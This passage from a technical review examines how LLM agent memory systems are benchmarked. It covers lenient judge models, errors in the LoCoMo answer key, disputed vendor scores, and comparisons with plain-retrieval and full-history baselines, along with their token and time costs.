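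A judge's scores usually match human marking more closely than F1 does. *REMem* (2026) tested both against a person's marks on 100 LoCoMo answers and found a correlation of 0.83 for the judge and 0.55 for F1. The choice of scoring method can also change which system ranks higher. In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), SimpleMem's F1 was more than twice A-Mem's (0.268 and 0.116), but with three different judge prompts A-Mem scored 0.48 to 0.51 and SimpleMem 0.29 to 0.30.

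Scores also depend on which part of the reply the tester grades. Chanhnourack measured how much a fuller set of retrieved evidence and instructions helped a reader model on LoCoMo. Average F1 rose by 2.0 points when he scored the whole reply, but didn't rise when he scored only the final answer line.

A closed set of answers removes most of these problems, but it suits only questions with short answers and plausible alternatives. If the agent sees the list, it can guess or use the options as search terms. If it doesn't, its free-form reply still has to be matched to an option, which a program can often do for dates, numbers and names. *MemLens* (2026), a test of memory for text and images, used fixed rules to re-mark 12,234 answers of this kind. The judge had accepted 5.4% that the rules marked wrong and rejected 1.0% that they marked right, so it was slightly lenient overall.

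### LongMemEval's rules for the judge

Wu and colleagues gave the LongMemEval judge different instructions for different types of question. Each instruction prevents some unfair rejections but also allows some poor answers to pass.

| Question type | What the judge accepts | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| The user's statements, the assistant's statements, several sessions | The right answer, an equivalent, or all the steps leading to it, but not part of the answer | A correct list of three doctors followed by a total of two |
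| Time | The same, plus counts of days, weeks or months that are off by one | "Two months" when the answer is three |
| Updated facts | The current value, even with earlier information beside it | "Leeds in March and Bristol in June" |
| Preferences | Correct use of the user's information, even if the reply misses some points in the key | A restaurant that suits the user's diet but not their budget |
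| Unanswerable | A statement that the information is missing or incomplete | A correction of the false premise followed by an answer to a different question |

The rule for updated facts is reasonable for a reply such as "You lived in Leeds until May and now live in Bristol", which is more informative than "Bristol". But it doesn't require the agent to say which value is current. A tester who wants to know whether the agent can tell the old value from the current one should add that requirement and count replies that leave the user to work out which is current.

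Most of these rules check whether the reply contains the right answer, which may favour long replies. In Chanhnourack's tests, the median reply was 522 characters for Claude Opus and 129 for GPT-6.1 Sol. He did not correct for this difference, so its effect on the two models' scores is unknown.

A small change to a scoring rule can change the order of systems at the top of the table, where a difference of one question is enough. For updated facts, Chanhnourack used a modified prompt that kept a warning against partial answers, which the official prompt omits. When he marked the same 72 answers with both prompts, 70 passed under the official one and 69 under his.

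### What agreement with people can and cannot show

Wu and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human experts on 410 of 420 answers, or more than 97%. The answers came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which both answered 30 questions of each of seven types. Eight of the ten disagreements concerned preferences or unanswerable questions.

A judge's rate of agreement with people depends on the mix of answers in the sample, so a high rate on one agent's answers doesn't show that the judge will score another agent accurately. Suppose that 2% of an agent's replies are too vague to be marked correct, such as "You live in a city in England" when the key is "Bristol". A judge that accepted all of these and marked everything else correctly would still agree with people 98% of the time. If another agent gave vague replies to 20% of the questions, the same judge would score that agent 20 points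 too high.

Disagreements between human graders and the judge cluster in borderline answers. *A-TMA* (2026) asked a person to mark 100 replies as correct, partly correct or incorrect without seeing which system had produced them. The person and the judge agreed on 72% of the 50 replies from LoCoMo and 80% of all 100, or 93% of all 100 when correct and partly correct counted as one category. Most disagreements were about how much credit to give for relative dates and for answers that left out a necessary detail. In *REMem*'s check of 100 answers, the judge wrongly accepted five that had incomplete lists or mistakes about time, and wrongly rejected two.

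LoCoMo answers seem harder to score than LongMemEval answers. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), judge models agreed with one another more on LongMemEval (kappa 0.89) than on LoCoMo (kappa 0.68). Some judges have been validated on very small samples. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports that its judge was more than 98% accurate, but this figure comes from 25 ordinary answers per benchmark.

### The audit of LoCoMo

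A judge can also be only as accurate as its key. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), the audit that Spencer cites, lists 99 errors in the 1,540 answers that most papers use, or 6.4%. They include the following:

- One answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB". In the conversation, the speaker says only "this beauty", and the caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in the search terms for a stock photograph, which memory systems never receive.
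- On a Thursday, a speaker mentions "last Saturday". The key gives the date as a Sunday, so an agent that works out the date correctly disagrees with it.
- In 24 questions, a statement is attributed to the wrong speaker.

A perfect agent would therefore score about 93.6% (1,441 of 1,540 questions), assuming the judge follows the key and rejects the true answer to each faulty question.

Penfield Labs also tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the settings and prompts used in published evaluations. For every question, the lab generated a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic. The judge accepted 62.81% of the vague answers, which identified the topic but missed every specific detail. It rejected about 89% of the answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

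The difference matters because weak retrieval tends to produce vague answers. Suppose two agents each answer 70% of the questions correctly, but the first gives vague replies to the rest and the second says that it doesn't know. If the judge accepts 62.81% of the vague replies and none of the refusals, the first agent scores 88.8% and the second 70%, even though both answered the same number of questions correctly.

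The 63% acceptance rate applies only to vague answers, and most systems give a mixture of vague and specific ones. Penfield Labs therefore goes too far in arguing that no score difference smaller than that rate can be interpreted. *LazyMem* (2026), for example, had three experts check every verdict on its own systems' answers. They found no errors on LongMemEval, and on LoCoMo the judge's only errors were to reject right answers. Some of these answers included a caution, such as that no exact date was available.

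Penfield acknowledges in a later post that it works on its own memory project, which gives it an interest in the reputation of tests on which rivals score well. But it published its scripts and the full list of errors, and others have found similar problems. The experts in *LazyMem* found 19 faulty answers among 314 LoCoMo questions (6.1%), including wrong dates and wrong people.

*Locomo-Plus* (2026) describes a case in which the answer key gives "the Sunday before 25 May 2023" for an event that happened on the Saturday. Two people marked the answer "Saturday" wrong, while a judge model that had access to the dialogue accepted it and flagged the mistake in the key. Agreement with human graders is therefore a poor measure of a judge model when the graders follow a faulty key.

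### Published scores and the 93.6% ceiling

Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026) collects LoCoMo scores that vendors claim for their own products. In the table below, the scores for RAW-RAG and Synthius-Mem come from each system's own paper. All of these scores are developers' claims about their own systems, so they don't show how the systems would compare in a single test.

| System | Claimed score |
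|---|---|
| ZeroMemory | 96.1% |
| ByteRover | 92.2% in one place, 96.1% in another |
| Zep | 94.7% |
| RAW-RAG | 93.7% and 94.6%, with different search models |
| Synthius-Mem | 94.4% |
| Mem0 | 92.5% |
| Dakera | 88.2% |

On the standard 1,540 questions, a score of 96.1% would be about 39 correct answers above the ceiling, while RAW-RAG's lower score is only two answers above it. A score can exceed the ceiling because the agent gave the same wrong answer as the key, for instance by making the same mistake about a date, because the judge was lenient, or because the tester used a different key or set of questions.

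Lenient scoring can help both right and wrong answers. According to Hebb Mind, a rival of Mem0, Mem0's judge prompt accepts a date within 14 days of the one in the answer key and a list with only one correct item. Under the date rule, an agent that correctly answers "Saturday" gets credit although the key lists Sunday, but so does an agent that is wrong by almost two weeks. Hebb Mind scored the same set of its own answers at 73.8% with its stricter prompt and 77.9% with Mem0's.

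Mem0's score of 92.5%, just below the ceiling, also needs explaining. If Mem0 got no credit on the 99 faulty questions, it must have answered 98.9% of the others correctly. That is possible, but readers would need the verdict on each answer to check it.

### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

The same product can have very different published scores. In 2025, Chhikara and colleagues, who developed Mem0, reported that Zep scored 65.99% on LoCoMo, slightly below Mem0. Zep responded with *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, which argued that they had set up its product incorrectly by giving both speakers the user role, which made Zep treat the two people as one, and by adding dates to the message text instead of using the field meant for them.

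Zep first claimed 84%. Mem0 replied that Zep had included the adversarial questions, and put the corrected score at 58.44%. On 1,540 questions, the difference is about 390 correct answers. That would fit an error in which Zep counted its correct answers to most of the 446 adversarial questions but left those questions out of the total. Zep then acknowledged a calculation error and revised its score to 75.14%, far above Mem0's corrected figure.

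| Source of the score | Zep on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues | 65.99% |
| Zep, first claim | 84% |
| Mem0's recalculation of that claim | 58.44% |
| Zep, corrected claim | 75.14% |
| Zep, later test | 80% |
| *EverMemOS*, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader | 81.06% |
| Zep's claim in 2026, as listed by Mem0 | 94.7% |

Some of the increase may reflect real improvements to the product, but the totals do not show how much. Mem0's scores vary just as widely. Its developers claim 94.4% on LongMemEval, whereas Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured 49.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 50.6% with Qwen3-32B in *Chain-of-Memory*. Bao and colleagues list 66.4% with GPT-4.1-mini.

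Mem0 has changed its design since its 2025 paper, and the amount of retrieved text also differs between evaluations. Xu and colleagues retrieved 20 items per question, while Mem0 normally allows 200 for its own scores, according to its *memory evaluation* page. The page reports an average of just under 7,000 tokens per search, which would be about two-fifths of an average LoCoMo conversation (16,600 tokens).

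Mistakes in the test software can have even larger effects. Hebb Mind describes a user who scored about 20% with Mem0's published code because the platform stamped each memory with the current date instead of the date in the history. The developers of AutoMem, another memory system, found that their test program had been giving the system 100% on adversarial questions. These questions have no answer field, so the program compared each reply with an empty string, which always matched. A separate error in comparing dates had lowered the system's score on questions about time to 22.2%, and fixing it raised the score to 92.06%.

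### Recalculating a published total

Readers can find some errors by recalculating the total from the scores for each question type. Bao and colleagues did this for Mem0's 2025 results on LoCoMo and got 62.14% instead of the published 66.88%. The original paper probably put three labels in the wrong order. The total comes to the published 66.88% if the score labelled single-hop is assigned to the 282 multi-hop questions, the one labelled multi-hop to the 96 open-domain questions, and the one labelled open-domain to the 841 single-hop questions. Mem0's seemingly strong 72.93% on open-domain questions, which later papers have copied, would then be its score on single-hop questions, the easiest type.

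A published percentage may also be an average of the scores for each question type, which gives a type with 30 questions as much weight as one with 133. Chanhnourack found two examples on LongMemEval. A system from Mastra has a published score of 94.87% but answered 468 of the 500 questions correctly, or 93.6%. OMEGA has a published score of 95.4% but answered 466 correctly, or 93.2%. The claimed result for a third system is 481 right answers, but its published files indicate that the reader received only the sessions with the evidence, which is much easier than searching the full history.

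### What to publish with a score

To make a score comparable with others, a tester should state:

- the version of the memory system, the models it uses to write and search the store, and how it receives the dates of sessions
- the reader model, its reasoning setting and the full prompt for writing answers
- the number of items retrieved for each question, whether a second model reranks them, and the average number of tokens passed to the reader
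- the judge model, its full prompt and the share of deliberately vague wrong answers that it accepts
- the version of the test, the question types left out, and the number of right answers for each type that remains
- whether the developers used the same questions to tune the system
- the number of complete runs, the score of each run and a confidence interval

Repeated runs and confidence intervals measure different kinds of uncertainty. Zep gives its corrected score as 75.14% ± 0.17, a range that presumably describes the variation between runs. It is too narrow to account for the choice of questions, since even 1,540 independent questions would give a 95% interval of about ± 2.2 points. The true interval is probably wider than that, because the questions come from only ten conversations. Chanhnourack allowed for this by resampling whole conversations instead of single questions.

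Marking also adds some uncertainty. When Chanhnourack reran the same judge on the same 500 LongMemEval answers, three verdicts changed and the total fell from 479 to 478, which is also the score published for Chronos. The 95% interval for 479 is 93.7% to 97.2%, so a gap of one question does not show that either system is better. Small differences are even less reliable within a single question type. Penfield calculates in *Proposal* that 56% of comparisons between systems on individual LoCoMo types cannot be distinguished from noise.

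Testers should also publish the verdict on each question. Readers can then compare two systems as they would the name and description pairs, by counting the questions that only one system got right, which they can't do from the totals alone. In Chanhnourack's first runs, Claude Opus led Grok 4.6 by three questions. Opus alone was right on 13 questions and Grok alone on 10, a split that chance would easily produce (p = 0.68).

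## Comparing memory systems with plain retrieval and with the full history

Testers can isolate a memory system's contribution by putting the same questions to simpler set-ups that use the same reader, prompt and judge. If a simpler set-up does as well, the memory system has not improved accuracy on that test.

### What each comparison run isolates

| Run | What the reader receives | What the score shows |
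|---|---|---|
| No history | Only the question | How often the reader succeeds through general knowledge or guessing |
| Full history | Every session, with no search | How well the reader finds and uses facts in a long text |
| Gold evidence | Only the passages needed for the answer | How well the reader does when search makes no mistakes |
| Plain retrieval | The best-matching pieces of the unaltered history | How far ordinary search gets when nothing rewrites the text |

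Comparing a memory system's score with that of plain retrieval is the most direct way to measure what extracting, rewriting and linking records adds. Comparing plain retrieval with gold evidence shows how much a better search could still improve the score.

The no-history run checks whether questions can be answered without the history. He and colleagues applied it to LongMemEval in *Memory Tax*, and Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) applied it in *LongMemEval-V2* to a test based on agents' action logs. Without the logs, the best of several leading models correctly answered 14.1% of the answerable questions. The score is low partly because the builders kept only questions that at least two of four leading models had got wrong.

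In their full-history runs, Bao and colleagues cut the middle out of any history longer than 128,000 tokens and kept the beginning and end. The score from such a run depends partly on what was removed, so a tester should report how many histories exceeded the limit.

Memory systems can beat the gold-evidence score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* that two did so on LongMemEval with GPT-4o as the reader. They explain that the marked passages do not always contain everything needed to answer a question. Gold evidence can also be too long for a model to read well. On LongMemEval-V2, Qwen3.5-9B answered 59.6% of the answerable questions when given complete logs of the relevant tasks, but 82.5% when given short excerpts around the evidence plus notes on procedures.

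### A recipe for plain retrieval

Plain retrieval has several settings, and poor ones can make almost any memory system look good. Two studies that varied the settings, by Bao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, support the following recipe:

1. Cut the unaltered history into pieces of 128 to 1,024 tokens, and keep the speaker and date with each piece.
2. Use the question as the search query, and collect about 100 candidates by embedding search, keyword search or both.
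3. Have a reranking model score each candidate against the question, and pass the best 5 to 60 to the reader.
4. Put those pieces in date order, and tell the reader the date of the question.
5. Give every system under test the same reader, answer prompt, judge and limit on retrieved text.
6. Choose the settings on other questions, then keep them fixed.

The ranges in steps 1 and 3 come from experiments on MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini. Leaving out reranking lowered the overall score by 3.9 points. Passing on only one piece lowered it by 11.7 points, and passing on 120 lowered it by 14.6. With 5 to 60 pieces, the score stayed within 1.3 points of the score with the default of 15. Piece size made no significant difference between 128 and 1,024 tokens.

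Neither keyword search nor embedding search is best everywhere, and using both protects against the worst results of either. On the questions about updated information in EverMemBench, a test with histories of about a million tokens, Liu and colleagues' system scored 73.9% with keyword search, 36.1% with embedding search and 52.2% with both. On BEAM, however, dropping embedding search lowered the score for following a user's preferences by 13.5 points.

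A common way to merge the two ranked lists is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each piece the score

s = 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are its ranks in the two lists. A piece that comes fourth in both lists scores 2/64 = 0.0313. One that comes first in one list and twentieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0289, so the piece that both searches rate fairly highly wins.

Date order matters most for changed facts. When Liu and colleagues gave the reader its ten blocks of history in order of relevance instead of date, accuracy on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts fell by 7.7 points, or about six questions out of 78. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.3 to 15.4 points. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any other type of question in that test. In date order, Leeds comes before Bristol, so the reader is less likely to take the older city as current.

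### RAW-RAG against twelve memory systems

In October 2026, Bao and colleagues compared RAW-RAG, their version of plain retrieval, with twelve memory systems, though they did not run every system on every test. RAW-RAG outperformed all the memory systems it was compared with in six of seven combinations of test and reader.

| Test | Reader | RAW-RAG | Best memory system | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
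| LoCoMo | GPT-4o-mini | 89.1% | MemMachine, 88.1% | 72.3% |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 93.7% | EverMemOS, 93.1% | 80.6% |
| LongMemEval, short | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.53% | Memora, 87.40% | 65.6% |
| MEME | GPT-4o-mini | 39.3% | MemMachine, 37.1% | 29.3% |
| MEME | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.2% | MemMachine, 44.7% | 63.2% |
| MemoryAgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | Memora, 43.8% | Too long |
| MemoryAgentBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.4% | Memora, 47.9% | Too long |

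Some of these leads are too small to be meaningful. The 0.13-point lead on LongMemEval is less than one question in 500, and switching to other embedding and reranking models raised RAW-RAG's score to 89.9%. Most of the rival scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, including Memora's 87.40%, come from earlier papers rather than new runs. On MEME and MemoryAgentBench, the researchers tested every system with the same procedure, so RAW-RAG's leads of 2.2 to 5.5 points there are better evidence.

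Systems with equal total scores can have different strengths. Memora (the memory system, not the benchmark of the same name) scored 97.4% on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts and 89.5% on its questions about time, compared with 91.0% and 81.5% for RAW-RAG. But on questions about what the assistant had said earlier, Memora scored 78.6% and RAW-RAG scored 98.2%. A developer who mainly needs current facts could reasonably choose Memora.

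The performance of the full-history baseline depends heavily on the reader model. On MEME, it scored ten points below RAW-RAG with GPT-4o-mini but twenty points above it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With a stronger reader, adding a search step can hurt performance if the history is short enough to read. Goel and colleagues' results on *STALE* with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna show the same pattern.

RAW-RAG also lost to two memory systems on PersonaMem-v2, a supplementary test of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about which reply suits a particular user. It scored 49.6%, while EverMemOS scored 53.3% and MemOS scored 50.7%. Both memory systems build a profile of the user, which may help when no single message is enough to answer the question. But two other systems that build profiles scored about 40%, so a profile alone doesn't ensure a good score.

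A system can gain an unfair advantage by showing the reader more text. RAW-RAG gave the reader an average of 11,356 tokens per LongMemEval question, partly because it expanded each piece to the complete messages around it. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, it scored 89.2%, slightly higher than without the limit, although some of that difference may be random variation between runs. On MemoryAgentBench, where six systems had the same limit, RAW-RAG still led with 48.3%, followed by an earlier hosted version of Mem0 with 44.7%.

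### Weak baselines in earlier papers

Many papers on memory systems report that plain retrieval does much worse. Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier evaluations and found that several had used settings that limit what the reader can see:

| Evaluation | Size of each piece | Pieces passed to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 128 to 8,192 tokens | 1 or 2 |
| Memobase (public settings) | 500 tokens | 1 |
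| Memora | 500 tokens | 3 |
| RecMem | About 2,048 tokens | 3 or 5 |
| BEAM | One user message and its reply | 5 |
| RAW-RAG, for comparison | 256 tokens | 15 |

One or two retrieved pieces cannot cover evidence scattered over four sessions. Some baselines were stronger. Wu and colleagues had already varied the size and number of pieces for the original LongMemEval, as had Hu and colleagues for MemoryAgentBench. The only thing the review found missing from these two baselines was reranking.

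Published scores for "RAG" on LoCoMo therefore vary widely. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the score is 30.2% in the paper on Nemori, 61.0% in the paper on Mem0 and 89.1% for RAW-RAG. The settings do not explain all of that range. RAW-RAG's reader also followed a seven-step prompt, which included listing the relevant passages, converting relative dates and checking for contradictions before answering.

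The review shows that these comparisons were weak, but not how much the weaknesses mattered, because the researchers did not rerun the old evaluations with better settings. Their own experiments clearly showed that passing the model only one retrieved piece hurt performance, which supports one of their two main criticisms. The other, that Nemori and RecMem used pieces that were too large, has less support, because the researchers tested none above 1,024 tokens and size made no significant difference up to that point.

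### Do updates and extra structure help?

The main argument for a memory system is that it keeps facts up to date. To see how often Mem0 does this, Bao and colleagues recorded every decision it made while writing its store, using a version that could still update and delete facts.

| | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 33,902 | 428,858 |
| Proposed updates and deletions | 4.39% | 2.46% |
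| Updates and deletions that changed the store | 1.90% | 1.34% |

Many of the proposed changes were duplicates or had the wrong format, so they had no effect. The researchers then turned changes off: they stored each proposed update as a new fact and ignored each proposed deletion. Accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 67.36% to 69.42%, or about 32 more correct answers, and did not fall for any question type.

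However, LoCoMo is poorly suited to measuring the benefit of updates. Uddin and colleagues found no updates or deletions before its questions, so turning off Mem0's edits could prevent mistaken changes while losing little. Mem0's edits did not help on LoCoMo, but a fair test of their value would repeat the experiment on a benchmark with many changed facts, such as StateMemBench or MEME.

The researchers also added three common features of memory systems to RAW-RAG and reran MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini:

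| Version | Overall score | Tokens used by language models in preparing the store |
|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 48.3% | 0 |
| Extracted facts instead of the original text | 28.7% | 46.3 million |
| A summary added to each piece | 42.5% | 21.6 million |
| A graph that links related pieces | 42.5% | 109.3 million |

The token counts leave out the conflict questions. On the same part of the test, preparing and searching the store took 12 minutes for RAW-RAG and 2.9 to 8.8 hours for the others.

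The poor result for extracted facts is weaker evidence against extraction than it looks. Each fact was limited to 28 words, so 15 facts gave the reader at most 420 words, plus labels and short quotations, whereas 15 pieces of original text contain up to 3,840 tokens. In part of the test, the reader also has to classify new messages by following labelled examples in the history. Extraction broke up those examples, and the score on that part fell from 47.7% to 15.4%. Retrieving more facts might have recovered some of the loss.

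### The same evidence with different readers

With plain retrieval, the reader model has to work out which facts are current. Bao and colleagues tested whether reader models can do this by giving them the gold evidence for *MEME*'s questions in date order. The table shows results for the Cascade questions, where the new answer follows from a stated rule and a later change.

| What the reader received | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
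|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Best memory system | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Full history | 3.7% | 48.2% |
| Gold evidence | 1.8% | 82.3% |

The two readers look equally bad with plain retrieval alone, but their results with the gold evidence show that they fail for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash can usually apply the rule once it has the right passages, so it needs better search. GPT-4o-mini fails even with those passages, so better search would not help it under that prompt.

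The prompt also affects accuracy. In another gold-evidence run, the prompt included the question type and an explanation of how a change affects the facts that depend on it, and GPT-4o-mini solved 34.1% of the Cascade questions. The two runs also used different selections of passages, so the instructions may not account for the whole gain.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash also scored 91.5% on Absence questions, where an old answer has become uncertain. That score is hard to compare with the 18.5% from RAW-RAG because the gold-evidence prompt for those questions included an explanation of when an old answer stops being valid.

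These results weaken the claim that a system must update facts before a question arrives. A capable reader can often update them when it answers, if it receives the rule, the change and the old value together. None of the memory systems supplied all three often enough to reach 10% on these questions.

### Near parity on standard tests

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with BRIDGE. This system is slightly more elaborate than plain retrieval, because a language model writes a note about each block of up to 2,000 tokens after reading the ten previous notes. BRIDGE keeps the original text, never updates or deletes a record, and builds no graph. For each question, it selects ten blocks and presents them in date order, three as original text and seven as notes.

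On LongMemEval with GPT-4o, BRIDGE scored 84.6%, compared with 86.0% for EmergenceMem, the best previously published system. On EverMemBench, it beat MemOS, the best memory system in that benchmark's own paper, by about six points with each of two reader models. On BEAM's 100,000-token conversations, it scored 37.0 out of 100, against 34.5 for LIGHT. That ranking depends on how the tester scores questions about the order of events. Without those questions, LIGHT led 37.5 to 36.0. The rival scores come from published results, so small differences mean little.

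Changing the model made a bigger difference. When Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the notes and answered the questions, BRIDGE's LongMemEval score rose to 91%. A developer who changed the memory system and the model at the same time could easily credit the wrong one for the improvement.

Parity may mean that the extra machinery in other systems is useless, or that the tests don't measure what it is good for. Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation. Most test questions are about the past, but users often want an agent to act on what it remembers without a reminder.

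### Requests that never mention the memory they need

To test this, Liu and colleagues wrote five sets of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, a user reviewing an outage mentions that every public-facing endpoint (an address where a web service accepts requests) needs rate limiting, which caps how often anyone can call it. The scenario's other nine sessions are about different topics. The user then asks the agent to write a new endpoint for resetting forgotten passwords. The agent passes only if its code includes rate limiting.

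Two other sets also depend on a rule that the user mentions once. In one, the user has banned the obvious way to do the task. The other continues for five turns and checks whether the agent still follows the rule at the end. In the remaining two sets, the user never states the rule, and the history only shows the same coding style or procedure several times.

The table gives the pass rate for each. GPT-4.1-mini was the reader for all four memory systems.

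| What the agent must do | BRIDGE | LangMem | Graphiti | Mem0 | GPT-5, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a rule | 35% | 80% | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Avoid a banned approach | 55% | 90% | 65% | 75% | 95% |
| Follow a rule for five turns | 40% | 75% | 70% | 55% | 95% |
| Follow a coding style shown by example | 81% | 47% | 76% | 46% | 95% |
| Follow a procedure shown by example | 88% | 55% | 49% | 50% | 84% |

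No memory system did best in every case. LangMem, which extracts separate facts, did best whenever the user had stated a rule. It was much weaker on habits the user had only demonstrated, because there was no statement to extract. BRIDGE's notes describe each block as a whole, which preserves the pattern of the work but makes a single remark easy to overlook.

Each set has 20 scenarios, so one scenario changes a rule score by five points, and the researchers do not interpret differences below about 15 points. The main differences over repeated runs were larger, with LangMem leading by an average of 36 points on applying a rule and BRIDGE by 31 on following a procedure. The size of the lead depends on the judge. On procedures, BRIDGE led the next-best system by 33 points under the main judge but by only 4 under the more lenient GPT-4.1-mini.

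LangMem's advantage also disappeared when the history contained many sessions on topics close to the rule. It passed 42.9% of those harder scenarios, about the same as BRIDGE at 43.8%.

The last column changes the reader as well as the text, so it is not a clean full-history baseline. The table has no plain-retrieval run either. The closest to one is a variant of BRIDGE that showed the reader all ten blocks as original text. This raised BRIDGE's score for applying a rule from 36.8% to 50.0% in each of two runs, so the notes were not helping with that task.

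BRIDGE's search had found the rule in all 20 scenarios of the first set. In the password example, the reader wrote the endpoint without rate limiting and only suggested considering it at the end. Liu and colleagues then added a step that extracted standing instructions from the retrieved notes and placed them at the top of the reader's input. The pass rate rose from 52.6% to 94.7%. A general summary in the same place lowered it to 40.0%, so the extra model call was not the reason for the gain. But the instructions and the summary also had different headings, and only the one above the instructions told the reader to apply them.

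If an agent finds the right rule but doesn't follow it, a developer may be able to fix the problem by moving the rule to a prominent position, which is simpler than adding a new memory system.

### When a memory system saves money

A memory system can be worth using even if it is no more accurate. It processes each message once, when the message arrives, and may then give the reader much less text for every question. The saving depends on how many questions the user asks. If W is the number of tokens that language models process to build the store, c₀ the number per question for the alternative, and c₁ the number per question for the memory system, the memory system uses fewer tokens in total after

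n = W / (c₀ − c₁)

questions.

On LongMemEval, BRIDGE passes about 5,900 tokens to the reader model for each question, while a short history has 115,000 tokens. If the system reads that history only once, to build its store, its total token count equals that of rereading the full history for every question at n = 115,000/(115,000 − 5,900), or about 1.05 questions. By the second question, the system has therefore processed fewer tokens in total.

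Plain retrieval is much harder to beat than the full history, because it needs no language model to build the store. RAW-RAG passed on about 4,100 tokens per LongMemEval question under the 5,000-token limit. Compared with RAW-RAG, a memory system that passed on 1,400 tokens would need about 43 questions to save as many tokens as it used to read the history once. A long-term assistant could easily receive that many. The number would be higher for systems that call a model several times per message, and generated text usually costs more than text a model reads.

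Some memory systems pass very little text to the reader model. In the five sets of scenarios, Mem0 gave it about 580 tokens and LangMem about 1,400, compared with 3,800 for BRIDGE. Others pass on more than plain retrieval does. On MemoryAgentBench, MemMachine averaged 26,297 tokens per question, compared with 3,916 for RAW-RAG. Testers should therefore measure how many tokens a memory system saves, if any.

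Time works in a similar way. Bao and colleagues timed six systems on ten *MEME* episodes with 110 questions:

| System | Building the store | Search time per question |
|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 50 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| EMem | 18 minutes | 4.4 seconds |
| MemOS | 43 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| MemMachine | 52 minutes | 3.7 seconds |
| Mem0 | 67 minutes | 1.1 seconds |
| EverMemOS | 137 minutes | 9.9 seconds |

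Mem0 and MemOS searched faster than RAW-RAG, which reranks 128 pieces for each question. If an agent can build its store in the background, the user notices only the search time, but the store must still keep up with the conversation. On one BEAM conversation of nearly a million tokens, added one message at a time, RAW-RAG took 20 minutes in total, MemOS 3.25 hours and Memora 27 hours.

Full-history runs also become impractical as histories grow, even where they are more accurate. On EverMemBench with Gemini 3 Flash, reading the whole history scored 7.1 points higher than BRIDGE but used 154 times as many tokens per question. With a history of 10 million or 100 million tokens, developers usually have to choose between different kinds of search instead.

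### Action logs of up to 115 million tokens

Most of the evidence so far comes from conversations. LongMemEval-V2 instead tests what an agent can learn from logs of earlier work on customised websites, including an online shop, a forum and an office system. Its 451 questions cover page layouts, the effects of actions, the steps in a task, recurring problems and false assumptions. The small version has 100 logs totalling about 25 million tokens, and the medium version has about 500 logs totalling 115 million. About half of the logged tasks failed, and some questions can be answered only from a failed attempt.

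In each run, the memory returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence, and Qwen3.5-9B answers from it. Wu and colleagues report accuracy and the time the memory takes to return the evidence.

| Memory | Small version | Medium version | Time per question, medium version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 seconds |
| Plain retrieval | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 seconds |
| Plain retrieval with added notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.3 seconds |
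| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26 seconds |
| Codex, searching files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 186 seconds |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 140 seconds |

Plain retrieval clearly does worse here. AgentRunbook-R, one of the researchers' own systems, stores excerpts of the original logs and two sets of model-written records, one of events and one of procedures. A language model writes separate search queries for each set. The records helped, but as an addition to the original text. On the medium version, removing either set of records lowered accuracy by seven to nine points, while removing the original excerpts lowered it from 57.0% to 33.5%.

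The two most accurate methods also leave the logs unaltered. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, searches them as files. AgentRunbook-C gives Codex written instructions, an overview of the files and a program for common searches. These additions saved time, but accuracy on the medium version differed by about six questions, too few to show that they improved the answers.

Codex's success supports searching more after the question arrives, not rewriting the history beforehand. However, part of its lead may come from a stronger model, since it used GPT-5.4-mini with a high reasoning setting while the other methods used the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B to guide their searches. The description of the plain-retrieval run also doesn't mention reranking, but reranking raised RAW-RAG's score on MemoryAgentBench by only nearly four points and would be unlikely to close a 30-point gap alone.

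A three-minute wait is acceptable before an agent starts an hour of work, but not in the middle of a chat. AgentRunbook-R takes 26 seconds, which is a compromise between the two.

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter logs, averaging 57,000 tokens, which many models can read in full. The logs come from six kinds of work, including web browsing, software engineering, database queries and games. People wrote 12 questions about each log, 2,496 in total. The questions cover what happened and when, which action made another possible, how a state changed, and what the essential facts were. A separate set of artificial logs comes from two simulated environments. Testers can make these logs any length, and a program generates the answers from the true state of the environment.

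With Qwen3-32B as the model, many memory systems scored below the full-history baseline. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons. First, methods that compress text were designed for conversation, where much of the wording can be dropped, but a single value in a log may determine everything that follows. Second, similarity search works poorly on tables, code and other machine-generated text, where two entries may differ in little more than an error code that is needed to answer the question.

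The paper's own system, AMA-Agent, records which actions led to which states and combines a search of those links with keyword search. It scored 57.22%, a reported 11.16% ahead of the strongest earlier memory system. GPT 5.2 scored 72.26% on the benchmark, but it is a stronger model than the one AMA-Agent used, so the comparison does not show whether AMA-Agent would help a model that can already read the whole log.

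## Finding the stage at which a fact is lost

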